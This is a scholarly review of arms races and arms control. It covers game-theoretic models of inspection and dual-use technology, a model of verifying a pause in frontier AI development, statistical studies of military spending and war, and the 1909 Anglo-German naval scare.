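The left side is the expected punishment. S is the most that the monitoring state can offer for compliance, since it would do better to abandon a deal that required more. A state that cheats loses this reward if its investment succeeds, because both sides then see the new weapons. It also loses the reward if the investment fails and the monitoring state detects the attempt. At a detection chance of 0.2, the expected punishment is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.18) × 2, or 0.53, which is less than the temptation, so the deal fails. At 0.4, the expected punishment is 0.87 and the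 deal holds. The threshold is about 0.27, so the deal can work even if the monitoring state misses nearly three in four failed attempts.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It rises when a state can arm quickly or when new arms would greatly change the military balance. A ban on nuclear weapons therefore needs closer monitoring than a limit of one hundred warheads, because a few secret warheads matter much more when the other side has none.

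Fear of war enters the condition through S, and in this example it helps agreement only as long as the threat to fight is believable. The dispute is worth 20 in total, and S is 2 because the monitoring state would respond to a collapse by fighting a war that destroyed 2. If war would destroy 4, both sides have more to lose, and the detection chance they need falls from 0.27 to 0.08. But if war would destroy 5, the monitoring state would rather tolerate the arming than fight. The punishment for cheating is then milder, and the detection chance needed rises to 0.44.

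### What inspectors learn

Inspection can raise the chance of detecting cheating above whatever minimum a deal needs. Coe and Vaynman prove that two states could always make a deal if inspectors learned only whether the inspected state was arming. This holds even if that state could build a decisive weapon quickly and its rival could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, if one side cheated, both would be where they would have been without a deal, and they would have saved the cost of arming until then.

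Inspectors usually learn more than whether a state is complying. Some may be spies, who can recruit sources or note which buildings to bomb. An overflight that confirms the absence of forbidden missiles may also show how weak the permitted forces are. The monitoring state then has better prospects in a conflict, and it cannot bind itself not to exploit this advantage. Under this transparency-security trade-off, inspection good enough to prove compliance may also expose military weaknesses.

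A deal with inspection must therefore meet a second condition, the security requirement:

1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

M is what the monitoring state would get from a conflict with a rival that is open to inspection. The right side is the total value of the dispute, 20 in the example. The left side adds the value of the present period to what each state could get by breaking the deal. The monitoring state would break it by attacking, and the arming state by expelling the inspectors and then investing. If the left side exceeds 20, no division can satisfy both states.

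Before any inspection, the monitoring state in the example would get 15 from a conflict. The deal survives as long as inspection raises this to no more than about 16.3. Suppose that unilateral monitoring gives a detection chance of 0.2, which is too low to deter cheating. If each further 0.1 shifts 0.5 units of the value of a conflict from the inspected state to its rival, inspection works at any detection chance between about 0.30 and 0.46. If each 0.1 shifts 1.5 units instead, the inspected state is already too exposed at a detection chance of 0.29, and deterring it from cheating at that point would take 0.35. No level of inspection then deters cheating without exposing the inspected state too much, so there is no deal, although both sides would gain from one.

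The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. Plants that make nuclear explosive material are large, few and slow. Turning that material into bombs takes little space and can look like testing ordinary explosives, so a ban on that step would require inspectors to visit many military bases. The trade-off also depends on the state. Inspections reveal little about a country where civilian firms own the relevant sites and a free press reports on the armed forces. They reveal much more about a dictatorship whose army runs the sites and which wants to hide corruption or dissent there from both its own people and foreigners.

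The model makes inspection look better than it is by assuming there are no false alarms. Real inspectors find ambiguous things, such as missing records or equipment that also has innocent uses, and closer inspection may turn up more of them. The model also assumes that enough access can make detection certain, which is plausible for reactors and missile silos but less so for software.

### Dual-use technology

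Civilian uses of a technology can make both requirements harder to meet. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) separates two properties that the term "dual-use" often conflates. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version. The second is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy.

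In the model's terms, a given amount of monitoring is less likely to detect a violation when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. Inspection is more dangerous when the technology is widespread, because inspectors checking one weapon will also see others that use the same parts or are kept at the same base, and may pick up trade secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time, which gave them 29 cases.

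| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to agreement (2 cases). Example: long-range rockets since 1970 | States avoid inspection or restrict it (16 cases). Example: warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States need intrusive inspection but can often tolerate it (6 cases). Example: nuclear technology | "Dead zone", where agreement is least likely (5 cases). Example: cyber weapons |

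Nuclear technology shows why the two properties need separate treatment. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so outsiders have to inspect it to tell which. But nuclear sites are usually separate from other forces, so an inspector there learns little about the army or air force. States have therefore accepted inspections they would refuse at an aircraft factory.

The most useful evidence comes from technologies that moved between categories, because the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell what the Soviet ones were for. By the late 1970s both superpowers relied on satellites for many military and civilian purposes. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In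 the first, Soviet negotiators wanted any ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspection might reveal too much about American satellites.

Rockets changed in the opposite direction. In the early 1960s Soviet missiles and space launchers shared boosters and launch sites, but by the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and looked quite different from the launchers. American negotiators then stopped demanding inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the change in the rockets, whereas Coe and Vaynman emphasise better satellite monitoring. Both changes happened within a few years, so their effects are hard to separate.

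None of the five technologies in the dead zone is covered by an effective agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention comes closest, but it has serious problems with verification. Five cases is a small sample, however, and one of them, motor vehicles, is an odd test of whether problems with inspection prevent agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. Inspectors may have to look deep into an AI system's code to tell whether it has a military purpose, and states will hesitate to show code that could reveal how their other weapons and products work. They conclude that controls on military AI face "insurmountable challenges", and suggest that states limit how they use AI instead of what they possess. Other states could then detect a violation from its effects, but only after the damage was done.

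This forecast goes beyond their data. They left out technologies such as electricity that only improve other weapons, partly because states gain little from agreeing to limit them. They describe AI as a similar enabling technology. A limit on one AI application, such as a particular type of autonomous weapon, might be easier to verify than a limit on all military AI.

### Restraint without a treaty

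States that cannot agree on inspections may still try to influence each other by what they build. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* defines tacit bargaining as trying to change another state's policy through one's own behaviour, where the result depends on both sides acting voluntarily. It cites a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin. While building 400 small missiles, the United States would temporarily take half its nuclear forces out of use by sending half its submarines to the Antarctic, mothballing half its bombers and piling 20 metres of earth over half its missile silos. If the Soviet Union did something similar within six weeks, the arrangement would become permanent.

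A state can make this offer without a signed agreement and withdraw it by digging up the silos. Such offers usually rely on tit-for-tat, in which each side copies the other's last move. Oye (1985) explains in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that this works only if each government can recognise what the other has done and control its own response. Satellites might confirm that earth covers a silo, but a cut in weapons research is much harder to see. A government can also fail to control its response, because arms manufacturers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has cancelled its own.

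Downs and colleagues add deliberate misrepresentation and mistakes in interpretation to these difficulties. Even small misperceptions can matter, because a state that wrongly believes its rival has increased its forces will increase its own, and a rival playing tit-for-tat will copy that increase. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* simulated rivals with biased intelligence about each other, and a bias larger than the one it assumed made tacit bargaining almost impossible. One strategy in the simulation, a cautious form of reciprocity, answers a friendly gesture with a smaller one, which limits the loss if the gesture was a trick but slows the process.

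Unilateral restraint requires less of the rival, but Oye notes that a government that gives up the means of attack may become easier to attack. Buying defences instead of offensive weapons may not slow the race, even though it seems safer. Downs and colleagues show that the rival's response depends on how sensitive it is to cost. Suppose that new defences make each of the rival's weapons 10 per cent less effective, so that it must pay about 10 per cent more for the same military effect. If it settles for 10 per cent less effect, it buys as many weapons as before. If it gives up only 5 per cent, it buys more, and if it gives up 15 per cent, it buys fewer.

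Tacit bargaining suits rivalries in which no single move matters much. Oye argues that military budgets fit this description because a state that sees its rival spend more this year can spend more itself next year. Tacit bargaining is less suited to preventing a surprise attack, which changes everything that follows. States can sometimes make a large bargain safer by dividing it into small steps, so that neither side risks much at once. This will not help if one secret step could give a state a decisive lead before its rival responds.

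### A pause in AI development

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a state has to respond to cheating on a pause in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Such a pause faces the same problem of secret cheating as an arms control agreement, though these systems are not weapons in themselves. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop making their systems more capable for 36 months, while both continue safety research. The danger is a breakout, in which one of them secretly resumes capability work. The response window is the time the other has to find out and restart before it loses its position.

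At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that made no further progress. This is twice its original lag because 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes.

The pause stops research on capabilities but does not stop either country from acquiring chips. Computing power doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every year because of diminishing returns. A secret programme that begins later starts from the same AI system with more computing power, so it catches up sooner. After two years, the follower needs only 5.7 months to catch up. The visible gap between the two countries has not changed, but the leader has lost more than half its time to respond.

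Gan then asks whether inspection can make up for the lost time. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A successful breakout is worth 3.2, and a country that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets 0.6. Inspectors would detect a breakout at an average rate of m findings a month, so the chance that they do so within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that they catch in time gets only the payoff from a race. Cheating therefore does not pay if

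m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing, so m can be at most about 0.056. The monitoring needed reaches this limit when the window falls to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause as the follower's catch-up time shrinks.

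| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | 1.0 |

Either of two changes to this baseline would extend the agreement. If the follower also had to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verified this, pausing would be worth more and the limit would move to month 25.5. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold through month 31.8. By then the pause would be due to end before a breakout could succeed, so the game no longer applies. If it cost twice as much, there would be no agreement. A two-month delay in restarting would bring the baseline limit forward to month 10.9.

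The dates are only illustrative because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence to estimate them. The shrinking window is more robust, but the model also assumes that the leader loses something important as soon as the follower passes the leader's frozen level. In the baseline, a leader that waited out the whole pause would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If only that final result mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive.

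With these payoffs, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating at the start of the pause would have only about a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time. A government that feared disaster if a breakout succeeded would want a much higher chance to feel safe.

Fear of a catastrophe has two effects here, much as fear of war did in the earlier example. In the scenario that Gan uses for calibration, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both governments believed this figure, the leader would rather keep waiting than race in response to a breakout, and the follower would know it. No amount of monitoring could deter the follower until safety research had made a race less dangerous. Given this belief and the baseline cost of monitoring, an agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

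Rivals with similar computing power have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for any agreement at the baseline cost. Growing computing power would also make agreement harder in Coe and Vaynman's game, because it would raise λ, the chance that a period's investment succeeds. If λ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 in the earlier example, the chance of detection needed for agreement rises from 0.27 to 0.68.

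Gan counts the resources that monitoring requires but leaves out the security risk of being inspected. Coe and Vaynman include that risk but treat the expense of inspection as negligible compared with that of arming. A model with both would probably give earlier dates for the end of the pause, because the monitoring needed rises throughout the pause and each country might refuse further access before it ran out of willingness to pay. The exception would be a method that let inspectors detect more violations without revealing more about the country they inspect.

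### One commitment problem or two

In these models, states arm and fail to agree for the same reason. A state would benefit from making a promise, but no higher authority will enforce it. In Coe and Vaynman's game, a state arms because new weapons would win it better terms and it cannot commit to forgoing them. Inspections could solve this problem, but they fail when the inspecting state cannot commit to ignoring what it learns. One state therefore fears that its rival will cheat, while the rival fears the inspectors.

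However, different conditions make each promise hard to keep. The temptation to arm depends on how much a lead is worth and how quickly a state could gain one, while the danger of inspection depends on what else the inspectors would see. An agreement can therefore become possible between rivals who remain as hostile as before if satellites improve or one side moves its missiles away from its other secrets, and two states with little to fight over may fail to agree if their weapons are hard to inspect safely.

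Not every arms race fits this account. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, talk alone can sometimes prevent a race, without any inspection. Agreement may also be impossible because at least one side prefers an arms race to mutual restraint. Oye calls this game Deadlock, and advises scholars who observe a conflict to consider this possibility before asking why cooperation failed.

Coe and Vaynman would reply that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, through an unequal treaty. That is a good answer if the government regards weapons as a cost. But a politician whose voters build the weapons sees the spending as part of the benefit, so S shrinks and may vanish, however good the inspectors are.

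How states negotiate can help distinguish these cases. If the commitment problem is what prevents agreement, states should accept limits that satellites can verify but disagree over access for inspectors. A government that rejects even limits it could verify by satellite, and that would leave its relative position unchanged, probably has some other reason to arm.

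## Statistical studies of threat and military spending

If states arm out of fear, a government in more danger should spend more on its armed forces than a similar government in less danger. Researchers have tested this with the military budgets of most countries. They have also used budgets to study whether arms races end in war, which they have disputed since 1979. Budgets are convenient because nearly every state has one, but they are an imperfect record of arming, and some disagreements among researchers come from the figures.

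### What the world spends

Many of these studies use figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5 per cent of world output, according to SIPRI (2026). It had risen for eleven years in a row and was 41 per cent higher, after inflation, than in 2016. Growth slowed from 9.7 per cent in 2024 to 2.9 per cent in 2025 because American spending fell. Spending in the rest of the world rose by 9.2 per cent.

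| Region | Spending in 2025 ($ billion) | Change since 2024 (%) | Change since 2016 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 1,065 | −6.6 | 13 |
| Europe | 864 | 14 | 102 |
| Asia and Oceania | 681 | 8.1 | 48 |
| Middle East | 218 (uncertain) | 0.1 | 36 |
| Africa | 58 | 8.5 | 45 |

SIPRI's press release attributed the increases in military spending to rearmament and "heightened insecurity", and many of them occurred near a war or a serious dispute. Ukraine spent 20 per cent more than in 2024, and Taiwan's rise of 14 per cent was its largest since at least 1988. But the biggest increase among the fifteen largest spenders, 50 per cent, was in Spain, at the far end of Europe from Russia. It brought Spain's military spending to just over 2 per cent of GDP, NATO's long-standing target, so pressure from allies may explain it better than fear of invasion.

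Few of the rivalries in these figures would count as arms races under Wallace's definition, which requires spending to grow by more than 10 per cent a year. Between 2016 and 2025, China's spending grew by an average of about 5.5 per cent a year and that of the United States by about 1 per cent. In 2025 Germany's grew by 24 per cent and Poland's by 23 per cent, but Russia's by only 5.9 per cent. But one year is a short period to judge by, and Russia's spending had already almost doubled since 2016.

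Coe and Vaynman estimate that the three historical cases they study make up almost 40 per cent of all global arming in the past two centuries, after adjusting for inflation. The cases are the American confrontation with Iraq from 1990 to 2003, the competition among the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The estimate is a share of military spending, so it presumably includes forces that these states would have kept without a rival. It does not show how much of the money an agreement could have saved.

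### What spending totals hide

These totals can change for reasons other than a change in arming. SIPRI counts military aid as the donor's spending, and American spending fell in 2025 mainly because the defence department received no new supplementary money for military aid to Ukraine or Israel. The United States kept paying for new submarines and nuclear weapons. It had also paid out only about half of the $127 billion in supplementary money it had set aside for Ukraine since 2022.

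Secrecy is a particular problem for research on fear, because the states that most alarm others often publish the least about their spending. One classified category made up about 79 per cent of Russia's national defence budget in 2025, up from 73 per cent in 2024. SIPRI has to estimate the totals for Russia and China, and its regional figures leave out North Korea, Venezuela, the United Arab Emirates and several other countries.

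A state may also spend more without getting more weapons. Sanctions forced Russia to import components through other countries at higher prices, which raised the cost of its arms. Meanwhile, it made up for some of its lost aircraft and armoured vehicles with cheap drones. Smith points out that a budget measures what goes into an armed force rather than what the force can do. If better guidance lets one missile do the work of three, a state can triple its striking power on a flat budget, and the race that followed would not show up in a study of spending. Totals like SIPRI's also do not list spending on military AI separately.

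Arms levels also have inertia, and Smith notes that last year's level is usually a very strong predictor of this year's. China has increased its military spending for 31 years in a row, yet it spent 1.7 per cent of national output in 2025, the same as its average for 2016 to 2024. That looks more like a budget following the economy than one following threats, although a government that felt safe could have let the share fall.

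Borrowing rules also affect military spending. In 2025 Germany exempted military spending above 1 per cent of output from its limit on government deficits. Its large increase in military spending that year therefore reflects the government's greater freedom to borrow, as well as whatever alarm led it to change the rule.

### Measuring threat separately from spending

To test whether threat raises military spending, a researcher needs a measure of threat that does not depend on spending. The rival's budget is a poor measure because each side's budget may be a response to the other's. War is also a poor measure because wars are expensive whatever caused them.

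Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012), in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, dealt with this problem by predicting conflict before they looked at budgets. They estimated the chance that each pair of states would have a fatal militarised dispute, meaning a military confrontation that cost lives. Their predictions drew on realist theories of international relations, which stress power and distance, and on liberal ones, which stress democracy and trade. They then combined the estimates for each country's pairs to get its overall risk for the year. A country with five hostile neighbours and a separate 2 per cent chance of a fatal dispute with each would have an overall risk of just under 10 per cent.

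Nordhaus and colleagues compared this risk with military spending in 165 countries from 1950 to 2000. They allowed for national output, democracy, arms races, the spending of friendly countries and any fighting under way. Each extra percentage point of risk raised spending by about 3 per cent. By that estimate, the country with five hostile neighbours would spend roughly 30 per cent more than an otherwise identical country with none.

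This is good evidence that military spending responds to danger and not only to the cost of wars already being fought. The effect is too small to produce an arms race unless the danger grows quickly. The risk of a fatal dispute would have to rise by almost two percentage points every year to push a budget's growth from a normal 5 per cent a year to more than 10 per cent.

The correlation between dispute risk and military spending is weaker evidence of fear. A state that expects an attack has a high risk of a fatal dispute, but so does a state that plans one, so ambition could produce the same correlation. The measure also reflects only how likely a dispute is, not how severe it would be. American and Soviet forces rarely fought each other, but a small chance of nuclear war could frighten a government more than a large chance of a border clash. The 3 per cent figure is also an average over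 165 countries, most of which were not great powers.

Budget inertia makes effects like this hard to date. If each year's budget carries over nine-tenths of any increase in the last one, a lasting new threat that adds 0.3 per cent in its first year will eventually add 3 per cent. A study of the first year alone will find almost nothing. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, used SIPRI data for 1988 to 2003 and got different results from comparing countries with each other than from following each country over time. Both results can be right, since a country in a dangerous region may spend heavily for decades without reacting much to events in any one year.

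How strongly military spending responds to threat also depends on the type of government. In a study of the long nineteenth century, von Hagen Jamar (2017) finds that democracies spent in proportion to the foreign threat they faced, while autocracies responded less. The proposed reason is that elected leaders answer to a broad public, which benefits from national security, whereas an autocrat's army may serve other purposes. If so, fear explains some states' military budgets better than others'. A democracy may also mistake an autocratic rival's build-up for preparation for an attack when its purpose is domestic.

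Great powers may spend more on arms as they grow richer, and *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* sets out three possible reasons: ambition, fear and a government's need for legitimacy. It uses statistical models to relate the output of five great powers to their military spending, then historical case studies to compare the three motives. Case studies suit that comparison because a regression on output and spending cannot show why a government wanted the weapons.

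Threat is much more common than arms races. In *Uncertainty, Salient Stakes, and the Causes of Conventional Arms Races*, Rider (2013) argues that perceived threat does not adequately explain arms races, because they are costly and states should prefer to settle their disagreements before one begins. Rider looks to uncertainty and the importance of what the states are disputing for the rest of the explanation.

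### Regressions on pairs of rivals

Other researchers have studied particular rivalries by estimating Richardson's equations, in which each state reacts to the other's arms. They use yearly budgets to calculate how much each side's spending changes when the other's does. If the reactions are positive and stay about the same over time, the equations describe the rivalry well.

India and Pakistan have provided some of the better evidence. Smith reports a fairly stable action-reaction pattern in their military spending from 1962 to 1997, but it seems to have broken down afterwards, at about the time both became nuclear powers. Sheikh and Aslam (2015), in *Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?*, fitted the equations to the years 1972 to 2010 and took the reaction coefficients as evidence of a race. That period spans the apparent break, so if Smith is right, the coefficients average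 two different relationships.

Sheikh and Aslam also found a positive grievance term for Pakistan and a negative one for India. The negative term seems more likely to reflect something like India's economic growth or its rivalry with China than contentment with Pakistan, which is its literal meaning. The two countries fought openly in 1999, during the period studied.

Results like these are unstable partly because Richardson left many choices to the researcher, and each can change the answer. His equations describe continuous change, so researchers with yearly budgets have to decide how long a reaction takes. They also have to choose between total military spending and its share of output, pick an exchange rate, and decide whether to allow for national income. If Pakistan's currency lost a fifth of its value, for example, its budget in dollars would shrink even if its army stayed the same,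 and a researcher might mistake the fall for restraint.

The period from 1962 to 1997 has only 36 yearly budgets for each country, which is very little data for choosing among so many versions of the equations. Smith warns that researchers can keep searching until they find a version that confirms what they already believed. When a version fails, they cannot tell whether Richardson or one of their own added assumptions was wrong. Regressions on the superpowers also had to rely on Western estimates of Soviet military spending, because the Soviet Union kept its real budget secret.

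According to Smith, most surveys of this work find only limited evidence of stable equations. Rivals may still have reacted to each other in ways the equations miss. Two governments that foresee each other's plans may raise their budgets in the same year, so a regression would find no delay between the increases. They may also react to a particular weapon or a crisis rather than to each other's total budgets. Even a stable reaction would not show the motive behind it, and Richardson's own equations don't show it either.

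### Whether arms races lead to war

Wallace (1979) reported that disputes between states in an arms race nearly always became wars, while other disputes almost never did. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, could not reproduce Wallace's measure of arms races. As Wallace described it, the measure could count a build-up by one side as a race.

Diehl also objected that Wallace counted each pair of opposing states as a separate case, which gave the two world wars great weight. A war between three states and three others, for example, would count as nine cases. Some pairs, such as the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, went to war with each other when a wider war was already under way. Diehl repeated the test on serious disputes among major powers from 1816 to 1970 and found no clear relationship.

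Sample tried to settle the argument by applying different measures of arms races to different sets of disputes. In most combinations, arms races made escalation more likely, though by much less than Wallace had thought. The last row of the table gives one of these tests, which applied Diehl's measure to a larger set of disputes.

| Study | Disputes after an arms race | Of these, wars | Disputes without an arms race | Of these, wars |
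|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl | 13 | 3 (23%) | 73 | 9 (12%) |
| Sample | 53 | 14 (26%) | 204 | 17 (8%) |

Diehl's result depends on only three wars that followed a race. If races had no effect, a gap as large as Diehl's would still occur by chance about three times in ten. In Sample's figures, 14 of the 53 disputes after a race became wars, compared with about six expected if races had no effect. A gap that large would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. This calculation treats every dispute as independent, but disputes that belong to the same world war are not.

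In Sample's data, nearly three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them.

All of these tests begin with disputes, so they leave out any that an arms race prevented. If two rivals armed so heavily that they avoided nine confrontations out of ten, but the tenth ended in war, a study of disputes would record only the war. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, therefore identified arms races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute took place. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes than other rivals, not fewer as they should have had if arms races deterred conflict, and were also more likely to go to war.

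### Rivalry as a common cause

Even a reliable link between arms races and wars would not show that races cause wars, because bitter rivals are more likely both to race and to fight. Suppose that a quarter of disputes between bitter rivals become wars, compared with a twentieth of disputes between other states. If racing does not affect either figure but bitter rivals race much more often, disputes between racing states will still become wars more often than other disputes.

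| | Disputes after an arms race | Of these, wars | Disputes without an arms race | Of these, wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals | 60 | 15 (25%) | 40 | 10 (25%) |
| Other states | 20 | 1 (5%) | 280 | 14 (5%) |
| All | 80 | 16 (20%) | 320 | 24 (7.5%) |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that arms races nearly triple the risk of war. The percentages in that row are close to Sample's.

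Gibler and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing rivals only with other rivals. They also used a selection model, which analyses how rivals get into disputes separately from how disputes become wars, so that hostility could contribute to both. Arms races were still linked to war. But some rivals are more hostile than others, and their hostility can grow just before they start to arm. A government may also arm because it expects a war. For example, Britain rearmed in the late 1930s, before the Second World War, but that timing is weak evidence that rearmament caused the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, had asked for tests of whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious, and these possibilities are still hard to separate.

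Recent research on military spending in general has found less danger. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) combined data on 161 countries over 75 years, allowing for lasting differences between countries, worldwide trends and recent conflict. Higher spending did not make conflict more likely in the short run. A 12 per cent increase, about the average yearly change in either direction, lowered the chance of conflict ten years later by about 2 per cent, or roughly half a percentage point, since countries were in conflict in 26 per cent of the years in the data.

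Benmelech and Monteiro argue that the true effect of military spending is probably more peaceful than this, because governments that expect a war spend more beforehand. There could also be a bias in the other direction, because a country that grows richer can afford a larger army and may face fewer rebellions for reasons unrelated to the army.

These results do not contradict those of Gibler and colleagues, because a spending increase by one country is not an arms race, and most of the conflicts in the data were civil wars. For wars between states, the country-level data showed no clear effect in either direction. Benmelech and Monteiro also studied pairs of countries and found that higher joint spending had no significant effect on direct fighting between them. When they included indirect conflict, such as support for the other country's enemies, higher joint spending reduced conflict in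 the longer run, but that estimate relied on only 61 conflicts.

The same 12 per cent increase lowered the long-run risk of conflict by 3.6 per cent in democracies and raised it by 0.84 per cent in autocracies. Benmelech and Monteiro take this as a sign that the effect of spending depends on whether a government means to deter or to attack. But regime type is only a rough proxy for intention, and a rival would learn little about a particular autocracy from the average.

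## What government archives show about past arms races

Government archives can help explain why states built up their arms, which military budgets rarely show. They hold officials' secret estimates of a rival's weapons, and historians who compared these with what the rival was actually building have found large errors in both directions. Britain in 1909 and the United States in the late 1950s expected far more weapons than their rivals went on to build. In the 1960s the United States usually underestimated how many its rival would build.

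Scholars call it threat inflation when someone exaggerates a rival's strength or hostility, whether by mistake or on purpose. An inflated estimate is evidence of fear only if the officials who acted on it believed it, and many people had something to gain from raising an alarm.

### The British naval scare of 1909

Before 1914 Britain judged its safety at sea by counting dreadnoughts, which were large battleships and battle cruisers. According to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, British planners had assumed that Germany would have at most 13 of them by the spring of 1912, when Britain would have 18. In early 1909 the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, calculated that Germany would have 17 by then and could have 21. Germany actually had ten in the spring of 1912.

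The alarm began with accurate information. Germany normally ordered warships on a timetable fixed by its published navy laws. In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that shipyards already had orders for two battleships that were not due to be ordered until April 1909, and the British naval attaché, Herbert Heath, confirmed the story. Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms company Vickers, went to look in February. A shipyard in Danzig turned him away, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on a large battleship. He also reported that Krupp, the main maker of German naval guns, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of 1909, about as much as the main British arms firms together used in a year.

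The British Admiralty wrongly assumed that German ships begun early would also be ready early. Its head of intelligence, Edmond Slade, saw no reason why Germany should not finish them in little more than two years, but German yards needed 36 to 40 months. British visitors had admired the yards and gun factories, but the surviving intelligence papers contain little evidence that the British knew about the German navy's hasty design changes or late armour deliveries.

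A better explanation was available from the start. In August 1908 Heath's predecessor, Philip Dumas, apparently told Admiral John Fisher, the navy's professional head, that the Germans were starting ships early to give their yards work during a slump. Ten days later Fisher passed on a report to that effect to Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy. In March 1909 Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, told the German parliament that promising the contracts early had secured a better price, and that a yard might begin work to avoid dismissing its men.

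On 16 March 1909, McKenna told Parliament that Germany would complete thirteen dreadnoughts by 1911 instead of nine. The United Press Association's *Grave Situation* reported that the speech shook most Labour members' resolve to vote against higher naval spending. McKenna told Parliament two years later that he had amended the forecast on 29 March, after the German government explained that it would not have thirteen ships until the end of 1912 (Hansard, 1911).

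This correction did not stop the order. The government had asked for four ships at once and for the power to begin four more if necessary, and in July it decided to build the second four. In his speech in Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*, McKenna gave broader reasons than the March forecast. Italy and Austria had each announced four large ships, and Germany had begun eleven in three years against Britain's eight. He still told MPs that Germany's only possible reason for starting a ship early was to have it as soon as possible. By 1911 he accepted that Germany had promised the contracts early "only for financial and labour reasons". He had also taken some large first payments as a sign that Germany was building faster, when they were larger because the ships were more expensive.

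The Admiralty gained ships from the alarm, shipbuilders gained orders, and the Conservative opposition gained a popular cause. The best-known person suspected of stirring it up is Herbert Mulliner, who managed the Coventry Ordnance Works and had warned officials about Krupp since 1906. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, a page by campaigners against the arms trade, presents the scare largely as Mulliner's work and says his firm received large orders after he left it. Seligmann doubts that Mulliner had so much influence. The Admiralty knew about Krupp's expansion by 1905, and when Mulliner first warned it, one of its officers asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". Yet the Admiralty trusted Dawson, whose employer also stood to profit from a larger navy.

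Seligmann makes a good case that the Admiralty believed its own warnings, though some historians have suspected otherwise. McKenna had opposed high military spending as a Treasury minister, and the prime minister had chosen him to restrain the navy, so he risked his reputation by demanding more ships. An admiral on the Admiralty's board also gave the figures of 17 and 21 in a private letter to a fellow officer, whom he had no reason to mislead. An internal naval handbook still recorded the early contracts in 1913, but this shows only that the navy believed in the contracts, which were real.

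Fear of what Germany could do explains much of the British decision. Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, wrote that the important point was "what they can do when the need arises". Statements about Germany's present plans could not relieve this fear, especially once the Admiralty had caught Tirpitz ordering ships ahead of schedule after he had denied doing so. Fisher explained that "we must have a large margin against lying". Domestic pressure probably contributed too, since the government would have found it hard to cancel ships that the public was demanding with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait".

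### Germany's reasons for building

The German fleet did threaten Britain, even though the 1909 forecast was wrong. In an 1896 letter published as *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations*, Tirpitz complained that German policy had overlooked the political value of naval power, which he linked to economic expansion overseas. *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), a draft memorandum in the collection German History in Documents and Images, contains his office's plan. According to the memorandum, Germany could not hope to cut off British trade, because Britain had too many ships and bases abroad. But Britain had no army able to protect it if its home fleet lost a battle, so a German fleet strong enough to threaten the home fleet would make Britain cautious.

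The memorandum set out a plan to raise the German battle fleet from one-third to two-thirds of British strength. It dismissed the objection that Britain would build more ships in response, on the grounds that Britain would have to replace many old ships and would struggle to find crews. This was a serious misjudgement. By 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts built or under construction and Germany had 26, or 58 per cent of Britain's total, according to the historian Dirk Bönker in 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015).

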